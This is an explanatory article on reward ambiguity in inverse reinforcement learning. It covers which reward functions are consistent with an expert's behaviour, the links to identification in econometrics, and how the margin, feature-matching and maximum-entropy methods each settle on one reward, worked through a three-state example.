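# Reward ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning: matching an expert's behaviour and matching its reward

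## What an expert's trajectories say about its reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out, from an agent's behaviour, what reward the agent is pursuing. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which gives a number for each step the agent takes, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that function. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging onto a busy motorway. A designer can reward the car for matching the speed of the traffic, but then has to balance that against the gaps to the cars in front and behind, among other things, mostly by trial and error. Recordings of people merging are easy to get, and IRL looks for a reward function that would account for them.

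The method works at scale. The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) is in Google Maps, whose developers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The fitted function improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

Behaviour cloning is a simpler use of the same recordings. It trains a system to copy the recorded actions and involves no reward. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) repeats two claims that date from the start of the field, that IRL generalises better than behaviour cloning and that IRL is ill-posed because several reward functions may make the same behaviour optimal.

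### Where the idea came from

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, introduced IRL in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). Arora and Doshi report that part of the case for it was that a reward carries over to new conditions better than a copied policy does. A slight change in the environment, such as more noise in how actions turn out, can make the copied policy useless and hard to revise, while the reward stays the same. Andrew Ng and Russell gave the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a phrase that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes.

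Ng and Russell name "degeneracy" as a key issue in their abstract, by which they mean that any given policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions. The extreme case is the reward that is zero everywhere, which makes all behaviour optimal, including the expert's.

Econometricians had encountered the same ambiguity when estimating people's preferences from sequences of choices, which they had done since the 1980s under the name of dynamic discrete choice. They call the ambiguity the identification problem.

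### A world with three states

The standard setting is the Markov decision process. In each state s, the agent takes an action a, and the dynamics give the probability of moving to each next state s'. The reward function R(s,a,s') assigns a number to that step. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Take a world with three states, A, B and C. From each of them the agent can move to any of the three (staying put counts as a move), and every move succeeds. The agent collects its reward on entering a state, and γ = 0.9. The expert has one reward function, and an IRL algorithm has come up with another:

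| State entered | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 |

A policy π is a rule that gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … of states and actions, and the return of a trajectory is its discounted total reward:

G = R(s₀,a₀,s₁) + γR(s₁,a₁,s₂) + γ²R(s₂,a₂,s₃) + …

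The value of a state under a policy, V^π(s), is the expected return from that state onwards. Q^π(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a first and following π afterwards. For the best possible policy one writes V* and Q*, and these satisfy

Q*(s,a) = E[R(s,a,s') + γ max_a' Q*(s',a')],

where the expectation runs over the next state s'. In the three-state world an agent that always goes to A has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. No policy beats that under the true reward, and none beats it under the learned one.

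The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted frequency with which the policy visits each state-action pair. For an agent that starts in C and always goes to A, it is 1 for "go to A from C", 9 for "go to A from A", and 0 for everything else. Multiplying each entry by its reward and adding the results gives 10 again. The expected return of any policy is likewise a weighted sum of rewards, with the occupancy measure as the weights. The true and learned rewards differ only on steps into B and C, where the expert's occupancy measure is 0.

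In the IRL problem, the learner has to find R from a set of the expert's trajectories. It also knows the states and actions, and usually the dynamics and the discount factor. Theorists often simplify by giving the learner the expert's entire policy, which is what it would have after watching the expert forever from every starting point. Even the entire policy doesn't determine R here. The expert goes to A from everywhere, which is optimal under any reward that is at least as high for A as for B and C.

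*Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind* informally describes the problem in terms of measurements of the agent's behaviour "in a variety of circumstances". Most formal work has used a single fixed environment, and much of the reward ambiguity comes from that restriction.

### Taking A away

If A is removed, the agent can move only between B and C. Under the true reward, the best policy is to go to B and stay there, for a return of 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. An agent that optimises the learned reward goes to C instead. Its return is also 5 under the learned reward, but 0 under the true reward, which is the worst possible in this world.

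*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) presents this case, giving the two orderings without the numbers. The paper uses it to argue against the habit of judging a learned reward by training an agent on it and watching what the agent does. While A is still there, the agent does exactly what the user wants, so the learned reward passes this test.

Behaviour cloning wouldn't have done better, since the clone only learns to go to A. But once A is gone, the clone at least produces no plan, whereas the learned reward still produces a definite but bad one. This doesn't refute Russell's argument, because the true reward does carry over, and an agent that has it goes to B. The expert's trajectories didn't show which of the two rewards was the true one.

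### Experts who make mistakes

So far we have assumed that the expert is perfect. Every IRL method needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the expert's policy follows from its reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists three models as standard in the literature.

An optimal expert takes only actions with the highest attainable value:

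π(a|s) > 0 only if Q*(s,a) = max_a' Q*(s,a').

A Boltzmann-rational expert takes every action some of the time, and better actions more often:

π(a|s) = exp(βQ*(s,a)) / Σ_a' exp(βQ*(s,a')).

The choices range from almost random when β is near 0 to almost optimal when β is large. Ramachandran and Amir built an early method on this model in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007).

An entropy-regularised expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, which a weight α > 0 scales:

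E[Σ_t γ^t (R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + αH(π(·|s_t)))], where H(π(·|s)) = −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s).

The policy that maximises this is again exponential, π(a|s) = exp(Q_soft(s,a)/α) / Σ_a' exp(Q_soft(s,a')/α). Q_soft satisfies the same recursion as Q*, except that α log Σ_a' exp(Q_soft(s',a')/α) replaces the maximum over next actions.

The two noisy models look similar, but the Boltzmann formula rates each action as if perfect play would follow it, while the entropy-regularised expert allows for its own later randomness. Skalse and Abate illustrate the difference with a choice between two train routes. One is direct, and the other is slightly faster if the traveller makes every connection. A perfect planner may take the faster route, but someone who expects to make occasional mistakes has reason to take the direct train.

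Economists derive the entropy-regularised formula without assuming that people like randomness. In Rust's 1987 model, each person makes the best choice given small private influences that the observer can't see. If those influences follow a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel, the person's choices appear to the observer to follow the formula above exactly. Rawat and Rust prefer this interpretation because they see no clear reason why people should care about the entropy of their own policy.

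The choice of expert model changes what the data can show. In the three-state world with β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational expert with the true reward goes to A about 50.6 per cent of the time, to B 30.7 per cent and to C 18.6 per cent. The entropy-regularised expert with α = 1 has the same percentages, because every state offers the same moves. Under the learned reward, the figures for B and C would be swapped, so a few hundred moves would normally be enough to reject that reward. The expert's mistakes show how it values the alternatives, but it makes fewer of them as it improves. At β = 20, it visits B about once in 22,000 moves and C almost never.

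Noise doesn't remove the ambiguity altogether, though. Rawat and Rust point out that one can always take the logarithm of the expert's policy and call that the reward. For an entropy-regularised expert with α = 1 this fits the behaviour perfectly, and it equals

log π(a|s) = R(s,a) + γE[V(s')] − V(s),

where R(s,a) is the true expected reward of the action and V is the expert's own (soft) value function. In the three-state world V is the same everywhere, and the formula returns the true reward lowered by a constant, which does no harm. In most environments some states are better places to be than others. The made-up reward then has the old dynamics built into it, through V, and an agent that optimises it under new dynamics will in general not act as the expert would. This is one instance of potential shaping, a way of altering a reward that leaves behaviour as it was.

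### What a recovered reward is for

How much the wrong reward matters depends on what someone means to do with it.

The learned reward in the example is as good as the true one for matching the expert's performance in the environment where the expert acted. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed an algorithm for this purpose and showed that its policy performs close to the expert's under the expert's own reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward. Imitation requires every policy that is optimal under the learned reward to do well under the true one. It isn't enough for the expert's policy to be optimal under the learned reward, because the all-zero reward meets that condition but also makes it optimal to go to C forever, for a true return of 0. The requirement is easy to meet once degenerate rewards are excluded.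 Skalse and Abate find the ambiguity unproblematic under all three behavioural models as long as the reward is used only in the environment where the algorithm learned it.

A changed environment is more demanding, because the reward must also be correct about steps the expert had no reason to take. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) measures how badly a recovered reward transfers across a collection of environments. For each environment, it takes the best value attainable under the expert's reward and subtracts the value, under that same reward, of the policy that is optimal for the recovered one. The score is the largest of these differences. In the example, leaving aside the entropy bonus in the paper's definition, the loss is 0 while A is there, and imitation only requires this loss to be small. The loss is 5 once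 A is gone, so the learned reward scores 5.

Economists mostly want rewards for this second purpose. Denmark has long had one of the highest taxes on new cars in the world, and the tax has varied so little that economists can't tell directly from past data what a lower one would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax and then computed what would happen under other rates. In their model, a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on petrol left most citizens better off, raised more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Preferences that reproduced past purchases but were otherwise wrong could have led to quite different advice.

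Sometimes the goal is to learn what the agent wants, with no intention of optimising the reward. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention a psychologist studying what motivates a mouse and a marketer trying to find out what visitors to a website value. A lecture from McGill University (2024) adds bee foraging and birdsong. The learned reward in the example is false as a description of the expert because it ranks C above B, however well it predicts behaviour in the original world.

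Understanding an agent's preferences doesn't require the exact reward values, however. Amin and Singh note that, when the reward depends only on the state, the values (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four states express the same incentives in different units and lead to the same optimal behaviour in every environment. The recovered reward therefore only needs to produce the same optimal behaviour as the true one in every environment. An accurate behavioural model also matters more when the goal is understanding, because an error in the model can make the inferred reward include a preference the agent doesn't have. Skalse and Abate find that even a mild error in the assumed discount factor or dynamics can produce a very large error in the inferred reward.

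## Which rewards produce the same behaviour

If an expert always acts optimally, a set of inequalities determines which rewards fit its policy. Ng and Russell derived these inequalities in their 2000 paper for a reward R(s) that depends only on the current state. Here R is a column vector with one entry for each state, P_π is the matrix of probabilities of moving between states under the expert's policy π, and P_a is the corresponding matrix for an agent that takes action a in every state. The expert's values satisfy V^π = R + γP_πV^π, so V^π = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix.

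The agent collects R(s) whatever it does in s, so its action matters only through the state it reaches next. The expert is optimal exactly when its own action leads, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every state, for every action a.

In the three-state world, these inequalities reduce to the familiar condition that the reward is at least as high for A as for B and C. (It makes no difference to the best policy whether the agent collects the reward on entering a state or while it is there.)

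Setting R = 0 turns every inequality into 0 ≥ 0, so the zero reward always satisfies them. Positive multiples and sums of solutions are also solutions, so the solutions form a cone with its tip at zero. The cone contains the true reward (1, 0.5, 0), the learned reward (1, 0, 0.5) and their average. Requiring strict inequalities excludes the degenerate zero reward but keeps all three of these, so it does little to reduce the ambiguity.

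*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces this question to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964, before IRL existed, whether one could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function by watching an optimal controller. Ng and Russell answered it for one kind of expert and one kind of reward with their inequalities. Later work describes the ambiguity by listing the changes to a reward that leave the behaviour unchanged.

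### Potential shaping

Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell found the best-known of these changes in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), while working on a different problem. Designers often add bonuses to a reward to speed up learning, and the bonuses can backfire. In one case they cite, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle got a bonus for progress towards its goal and no penalty for moving away, so it rode in circles. They wanted to know which bonuses are safe. Their answer was potential shaping:

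R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s),

where the potential Φ is any function that gives a number for each state. Along a trajectory, the discounted additions cancel in pairs:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Over T steps, shaping changes the discounted return by γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The first term shrinks to zero as T grows, so shaping lowers the return of every trajectory from s₀ by the same amount, Φ(s₀), and does not change the differences in return between policies.

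The individual rewards can change a great deal. Take the true reward in the three-state world and let Φ be 5 in B and 0 in A and C. With γ = 0.9, the shaped reward is:

| | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| from A | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| from B | −4 | 0 | −5 |
| from C | 1 | 5 | 0 |

With the rewards in this table, an agent that starts in A collects 10 if it never leaves, and 5 − 0.9 × 4 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.5 if it visits B once and then stays in A. The original reward gives the same two totals. Someone reading the table might well conclude, wrongly, that the agent's main aim is to get to B.

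Adding a constant c to every reward is the special case in which Φ equals −c/(1 − γ) everywhere. In tasks that end, Φ has to be 0 in every terminal state, because otherwise the sum of rewards includes an extra term that depends on how the task ended. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) includes this condition in its definition of Φ.

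Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If an addition to the reward doesn't have the shaping form, there are some dynamics and some original reward for which it makes every originally optimal policy suboptimal. For example, suppose the addition is 1 for each move from A to B and nothing for the move back. An agent that shuttles between A and B then collects 1.5 and 1 in turn, for a return of about 12.6, which is more than it would get by staying in A.

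The converse of the shaping result applies to reward additions that must preserve optimal behaviour for all dynamics and all rewards. An IRL algorithm usually has data from one environment, where the expert's behaviour is consistent with more rewards than those related by shaping, as Cao and colleagues note.

### Rewards for outcomes the agent can't choose

Suppose that "go to A" works nine times in ten and otherwise lands the agent in B. If the true reward is 1 for arriving in A and 0.5 for arriving in B, the action earns an average reward of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. The average is the same if the reward for this action is instead 0 for arriving in A and 9.5 for slipping into B. The agent now gets more reward when it slips, but it can't control whether it slips, so it acts exactly as before.

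Skalse and colleagues call this S'-redistribution. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ differ by S'-redistribution if

E[R₁(s,a,s')] = E[R₂(s,a,s')] for every state s and action a,

with the expectation over the next state s'. Rewards for impossible steps don't enter the expectation, so S'-redistribution can change them freely. In the original three-state world, where every move succeeds, it can do nothing else.

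Skalse and colleagues prove that even the exact value Q*(s,a) of every action determines the reward only up to S'-redistribution. Many earlier papers don't mention this ambiguity because they assume that the reward depends only on the state, or on the state and action. With fixed dynamics, a reward that depends on the state and action is general enough, because replacing R(s,a,s') with its average over next states doesn't change Q*. But the average depends on the dynamics, so two rewards with the same average in one environment can have different averages in another.

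### Everything that keeps the best policy best

If all that matters is which actions are optimal, the reward can change much more. Skalse and Abate define an optimality-preserving transformation from R₁ to R₂ by the existence of a function ψ of the state such that

E[R₂(s,a,s') + γψ(s')] ≤ ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a is an optimal action under R₁. The definition works as a recipe. Choose any numbers ψ(s) to be the new optimal values. For each action that was optimal, set the expected reward to ψ(s) − γE[ψ(s')], so that the action achieves the new value exactly. For every other action, set the reward anywhere below that.

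The learned reward in the three-state example follows this recipe with ψ = 10 everywhere. Going to A gives 1 + 9 = 10, satisfying the required equality. Going to B gives 0 + 9 = 9 and going to C gives 0.5 + 9 = 9.5, both below 10. The recipe also allows rewards of −1,000 for B and 0.99 for C. Potential shaping, S'-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number are also optimality-preserving transformations.

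A reward of 1 whenever the agent does what the expert would have done, and 0 otherwise, also fits any expert with a single best action in each state. It doesn't explain why the expert chooses those actions. Cao and colleagues mention a looser version, in which the positive reward can differ from state to state. That version doesn't always reproduce the expert's behaviour, because an agent may give up a small reward now to reach a state with a large one.

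### The best policy and the ranking of all policies

Two rewards can have the same optimal policy but rank other policies differently. The true reward ranks going to B forever above going to C forever, and the learned reward ranks them the other way round. Training often stops before it finds the best policy, so an algorithm using the learned reward could keep a policy that visits C over one that visits B. For algorithms that may miss the optimum, Skalse and colleagues suggest requiring the learned reward to put all policies in the right order, not just to have the right set of optimal policies. They left open which changes to a reward preserve this order.

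Skalse and Abate show that two rewards have the same optimal policies, under given dynamics and a given discount factor, if and only if they differ by an optimality-preserving transformation. They also show that two rewards have the same policy ordering if and only if they differ by some combination of potential shaping, S'-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number.

The result about ordering has a geometric explanation. A policy's expected return is a sum of rewards weighted by its occupancy measure, and the occupancy measures of all policies form a convex set. If two reward functions rank every point of that set the same way, then on that set one expected return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The two rewards therefore differ only by a positive scaling and a change that adds the same amount to every policy's return. The only changes that add the same amount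 to every return are combinations of shaping and S'-redistribution.

With these classes in hand, Skalse and Abate work out what each behavioural model leaves open when the learner knows the expert's whole policy, the dynamics and the discount factor:

| Expert | The policy fixes the reward up to | Does this settle the optimal policies? | Does it settle the policy ordering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | potential shaping and S'-redistribution | yes | yes |
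| Entropy-regularised | potential shaping and S'-redistribution | yes | yes |
| Optimal | optimality-preserving transformations | yes | almost never |

"Almost never" allows for small exceptions. For instance, with one state and three actions, an expert that uses two of the actions shows that the third is worst, so the ordering of all three is known.

The last row also assumes that the expert takes every optimal action some of the time. If A and B were equally good and the expert always went to A, an observer couldn't distinguish the tie from a preference for A, and so couldn't be certain even of the set of optimal policies.

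### Why mistakes are informative

Under the models in the table, imperfect experts reveal more about the reward than perfect ones. Both show which action is best, but a noisy expert also shows by how much, because it makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

In the three-state world Q* is 1 + 9 = 10 for going to A, 9.5 for going to B and 9 for going to C. The exponentials of these values are in the ratio 2.718 to 1.649 to 1, which is where the Boltzmann-rational expert's 50.6, 30.7 and 18.6 per cent at β = 1 come from. An observer can run the calculation backwards, because

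log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = β[Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,b)].

The logarithms of 50.6/30.7 and 30.7/18.6 are both 0.5, so A is worth 0.5 more than B, and B is worth 0.5 more than C. The perfect expert's choices never revealed the difference between B and C.

The calculation depends on the inverse temperature, β. If β were 2, the same frequencies would imply gaps of 0.25. Doubling the true reward while β stays at 1 would change the frequencies to 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 per cent, and an observer who didn't know β couldn't tell a doubled reward from a more careful expert. Scale is missing from the first two rows of the table only because the theorems assume that the learner knows β or, for the entropy-regularised expert, the weight α. Getting this value wrong does little harm, because Skalse and Abate show that it only multiplies the inferred reward by a positive number, which leaves the policy ordering intact.

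Noise also rules out the zero reward. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the usual example, a constant reward that fits any behaviour, gives the false impression that rewards are never identifiable. An entropy-regularised agent with a constant reward acts only to maximise randomness, so in the three-state world it would go to each state a third of the time, unlike the expert.

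What noise can't reveal is how good each state is overall. The frequencies in a state depend on differences between its actions, and adding the same amount to the value of every action there changes none of them. Cao and colleagues express this exactly for the entropy-regularised expert. Take the expert's policy π and choose any function v of the state. There is then exactly one reward that produces π and has v as its (soft) value function:

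R(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')].

With v = 0 everywhere and α = 1, this reward is the logarithm of the policy. Every other choice of v gives a shaped version of it. Counting confirms the result. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent facts, which leaves n numbers free. In the three-state world, there are nine unknowns and six facts, so three numbers are free. Observing the same agent in a second, sufficiently different environment can determine the reward up to a constant.

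Cao and colleagues trace the difficulty to how an action's value combines its immediate reward with the value of the states it leads to. An agent may go through a door because it likes doors or because it likes what is behind this one, and it goes through equally often in either case.

These results assume unlimited data. With enough of it, an observer could recover the gap between B and C even from the three-state expert with β = 20. But that expert goes to C only about once in 500 million moves, so in practice nobody would watch it long enough to measure the gap.

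The information in the expert's mistakes also comes entirely from the assumed formula for how the expert makes them. Skalse and colleagues warn of a trade-off: a source of data can look less ambiguous because the assumptions about it are less realistic. If people's mistakes don't follow the formula, the observer still gets gaps that look exact but may be wrong.

### Experts who stay on one path

So far the learner has known what the expert would do in every state. Recorded trajectories show only the states that the expert visits.

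This matters little for the two noisy experts. They take every action some of the time, so they eventually reach every reachable state. The only further ambiguity is in the reward for steps that can never occur from where the expert starts.

A recording of an optimal expert can leave out whole regions of the state space. If the expert in the three-state world starts in A, it stays there, and the recording shows nothing else. Suppose the true reward is changed to give 3 for staying in C and −20 for entering C from A or B. Going from A to C then gives −20 and leads to a state worth 30, for a total of −20 + 0.9 × 30 = 7, so staying in A, which is worth 10, is still best. The changed reward therefore fits the recording perfectly. But an agent with this reward would never leave C if it started there, whereas the expert would go straight to A.

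The −20 is necessary. Skalse and colleagues show that rewards off the expert's path are essentially unconstrained, except that the rewards for steps leaving the path may have to offset the rewards beyond it, so that the expert has no reason to leave.

### The same result in economics

Economists knew most of this much earlier. John Rust's *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes* (1994) showed that dynamic choice data don't determine people's rewards without further assumptions. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar's *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002) then showed how much of the reward the data leave undetermined. IRL researchers published the corresponding theorem in 2021.

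The two fields can share the theorem because Rust's private influences and the entropy bonus lead to the same formula for choices. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that an agent with private influences and an agent with an entropy bonus also produce the same distribution of trajectories, provided that the influences average zero and have the matching scale. Under these conditions, no amount of data on states and actions could distinguish the two agents.

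Kang also gives a short proof of Magnac and Thesmar's result in the language of IRL. Adding Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s')] to the reward, which is potential shaping with the sign of Φ reversed, raises the value of every action in state s by Φ(s). This multiplies the numerator and denominator of each choice probability by exp(Φ(s)), which cancels, so the probabilities stay the same. The harder half of the theorem is that any two rewards with the same choice probabilities, dynamics and discount factor differ by such a term.

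Economists usually deal with the ambiguity by choosing an anchor action in each state and declaring its reward to be 0. In Rust's well-known model of when a bus company replaces its engines, the anchor is the decision to replace. One known reward per state is exactly enough to settle the n free numbers. With α = 1 and a_s as the anchor in state s, the value function has to satisfy

V(s) = −log π(a_s|s) + γE[V(s')],

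where the expectation is over the states that a_s leads to. Everything here except V is known, and the equation has a single solution. Once V is known, the observed frequencies give the value of every other action relative to the anchor, and subtracting the discounted value of the next state leaves the reward.

In the three-state world, with "go to A" as the anchor, −log 0.506 is about 0.68, so V is 6.8 in every state. The recovered rewards are 0 for A, −0.5 for B and −1 for C, each 1 less than the true reward.

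Kang calls the anchor a normalisation and not a restriction, since it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. This is true for behaviour in the original environment. But the example worked only because going to A has the same true reward from every state. If the anchor action's true reward is lower in some states than in others, setting it to 0 everywhere moves the difference into the rewards of the other actions, in the form of a potential. The recovered reward still fits the data perfectly, but it will generally predict the wrong behaviour when the dynamics change. An economist who uses an anchor therefore needs some reason from outside the data to believe that the anchor action's reward is 0 in every state.

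### Environments that reveal more

Which numbers in a reward are left undetermined by behaviour depends on the setting as well as on the expert. Kim and colleagues studied entropy-regularised experts in deterministic environments where every trajectory has the same number of steps. Such an expert produces each trajectory with a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so comparing how often two trajectories from the same starting state occur gives the difference between their totals. They call a reward weakly identifiable when behaviour determines the totals of trajectories up to a constant, and strongly identifiable when it determines the reward of every action in every state up to a constant.

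Whether one can work out individual rewards from trajectory totals depends on which moves the environment allows. In a building where every move leads from a corridor to a room or from a room to a corridor, all trajectories of the same length from the same start are in rooms at the same moments. Adding 1 to the reward of every action taken in a room therefore raises all their totals by the same amount and doesn't change behaviour. If the agent can also stand still in one of the rooms, trajectories of the same length can spend different amounts of time in rooms, and the added reward visibly affects behaviour.

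Kim and colleagues prove a general condition for environments in which an agent can get from any state and action to any other. The reward is strongly identifiable for a long enough horizon if the environment is aperiodic, meaning that no number greater than 1 divides the length of every loop in it. If the environment is periodic, the reward is not strongly identifiable for any horizon. One state where the agent can stay put is enough to make the environment aperiodic, so they advise a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values in a maze to give the mouse somewhere it can stay put. The three-state world meets the condition because staying put is one of the moves.

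This result differs from the count of three free numbers for the same world because the episode now ends at a fixed time. On the last step, the agent's choices reflect only the immediate reward. One step earlier, they reflect that step's reward and only one more. The change in behaviour as the end approaches therefore separates immediate reward from expected future reward. In terms of shaping, the leftover term γ^TΦ(s_T) no longer vanishes, so a potential rewards some final states more than others and alters behaviour.

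But the conditions are demanding. The expert must know when the task ends and plan for it, and its reward for a given action must not change over time. The observer must also know the expert's reward for the final state. Kim and colleagues assume this reward is zero, and Cao and colleagues extend the result to any known final reward and to stochastic environments. If the final reward is unknown, subtracting Φ from it cancels the leftover term, and the shaping ambiguity returns in full.

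Random transitions can make the reward more ambiguous. In a counterexample by Kim and colleagues, every action leads to a uniformly random state, and one state has a reward 10 higher than the rest. Actions don't affect where the agent goes, so it chooses them uniformly at random, as it would if all states had the same reward. Assuming that the reward depends only on the state often helps, but it doesn't here. Kang gives the condition under which that assumption determines the reward up to a constant, for an entropy-regularised expert in an infinite-horizon task. The difference Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s')] must depend on the action for every non-constant Φ. It does in the three-state world, because different actions lead to different states, but it never does in the random world, where any state reward fits the expert's behaviour.

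Nearly all of these theorems assume finitely many states and actions, but a robot arm's joint angles are continuous. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the identifiability results to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, for entropy-regularised experts with a fixed horizon. They also show that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrated trajectories, even if the expert's trajectories don't cover all the states. They measure this error by how sharply the fit to the data worsens as the weights change. An error that turns one reward into another producing the same behaviour doesn't affect the fit, so it counts as zero however large it is, and more demonstrations don't reduce it.

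## How the standard methods settle on one reward

An IRL algorithm has to return an answer even though the expert's behaviour fits a whole class of rewards, so every method needs a rule for choosing. The rule is often hard to see inside an optimisation problem, but the three-state world makes it easier to see. The perfect expert's behaviour there gives no information about how B compares with C, so anything a method's answer implies about that comparison comes from the rule.

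### The widest margin

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* proposes choosing the reward that separates the expert's policy as far as possible from other policies. The input is the expert's policy and the dynamics. In the version that The Gradient explains, the algorithm maximises

Σ_s [Q^π(s,π(s)) − max_{a≠π(s)} Q^π(s,a)] − λ Σ_s |R(s)|,

which adds up the expert's margin over the next-best action in every state and subtracts a penalty. The reward must also satisfy the inequalities that make the expert optimal, and no |R(s)| may exceed a bound R_max. Without the bound, doubling the reward would double the margin and there would be no best answer. The penalty favours rewards that are zero in most states, and the user sets its weight λ. A linear program solves the whole problem efficiently.

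In the three-state world, the margin in each state is the reward for A minus the higher of the other two. With R_max = 1, the result depends on λ:

| Weight of the penalty | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ below 1.5 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| λ between 1.5 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| λ above 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expert's behaviour is the same in all three rows. Its true margin is 0.5, which none of the rows reproduces.

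The method guarantees that the expert's policy is optimal under the recovered reward, and uniquely optimal if every margin is positive, but not that this reward is the expert's. Ng and Russell call the rule a heuristic, and an expert's second choice may well be nearly as good as its first. But the rule at least gives B and C the same reward, so the agent has no preference between them if A disappears, whereas under the learned reward from the first section it goes to C.

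Large problems need further approximations. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) list sampling the constraints, writing the reward as a weighted sum of features, and penalising violated constraints in case no such reward makes the expert optimal. The slides describe the original algorithm for problems without a model of the environment as not very practical, but an important first step.

### Matching feature counts

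Abbeel and Ng avoided having to find the right reward. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of k known features, R(s) = w·φ(s), where each feature lies between 0 and 1 and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. For a car, the features might record whether it has just hit something or is in the middle lane. The feature expectations of a policy are its discounted feature counts:

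μ(π) = E[Σ_t γ^t φ(s_t)].

Since the weights don't change over time, they come out of the sum, and the expected return of any policy is w·μ(π). If a learner's policy π̃ has nearly the same feature counts as the expert's policy π_E, the difference in their returns is

|w·μ(π̃) − w·μ(π_E)| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π̃) − μ(π_E)‖₂ ≤ ε,

where ε is the distance between the two vectors of counts. The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because the length of w is at most 1. The bound is the same for every permitted w. The learner therefore performs almost as well as the expert whatever the expert's weights are, and nothing in the argument identifies them.

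The algorithm starts with a random policy. At each step, it finds the weights under which the expert beats all the policies found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It stops when no weights give the expert a margin of more than ε. Some mixture of the collected policies, which picks one of them at random with fixed probabilities at the start of each run, then has feature counts within ε of the expert's.

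The weights the algorithm finds can depend on its random initial policy. Suppose the features in the three-state world record which state the agent enters, so the expert's counts are (10, 0, 0). If the initial policy always goes to C, its counts are (0, 0, 10), and the algorithm chooses weights proportional to the difference, (1, 0, −1). The best policy for these weights is to go to A, which matches the expert, so the algorithm stops. If the initial policy always goes to B, the weights are proportional to (1, −1, 0), but the final policy is the same.

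Up to scale and a constant, (1, 0, −1) is the true reward from the first section, and (1, −1, 0) is the wrong one. Which one resulted depended on the random initial policy.

Abbeel and Ng also bound the number of demonstrations needed for good performance. For three features and γ = 0.9, about 2,900 trajectories are enough to come within 1 of the expert's return with 95 per cent confidence. If the true reward isn't quite a weighted sum of the features, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest error in that approximation.

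### The most random trajectories

Many policies and mixtures of policies can have the same feature counts, so feature matching doesn't determine behaviour either. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolved this by choosing the most random distribution of trajectories that has the expert's feature counts. If f_ζ is the vector of feature counts along trajectory ζ, and f̃ is the average over the demonstrations, the method maximises

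−Σ_ζ P(ζ) log P(ζ) subject to Σ_ζ P(ζ) f_ζ = f̃ and Σ_ζ P(ζ) = 1.

Attaching a multiplier θ to the feature constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives log P(ζ) = θ·f_ζ + constant, or

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ).

The multipliers θ are the reward weights. Two trajectories with the same total reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a trajectory's probability by e. The algorithm finds θ by gradient ascent on the log-likelihood of the demonstrations. The gradient is f̃ minus the feature counts expected under the current weights. At the maximum, the expected counts equal f̃, so Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee also applies.

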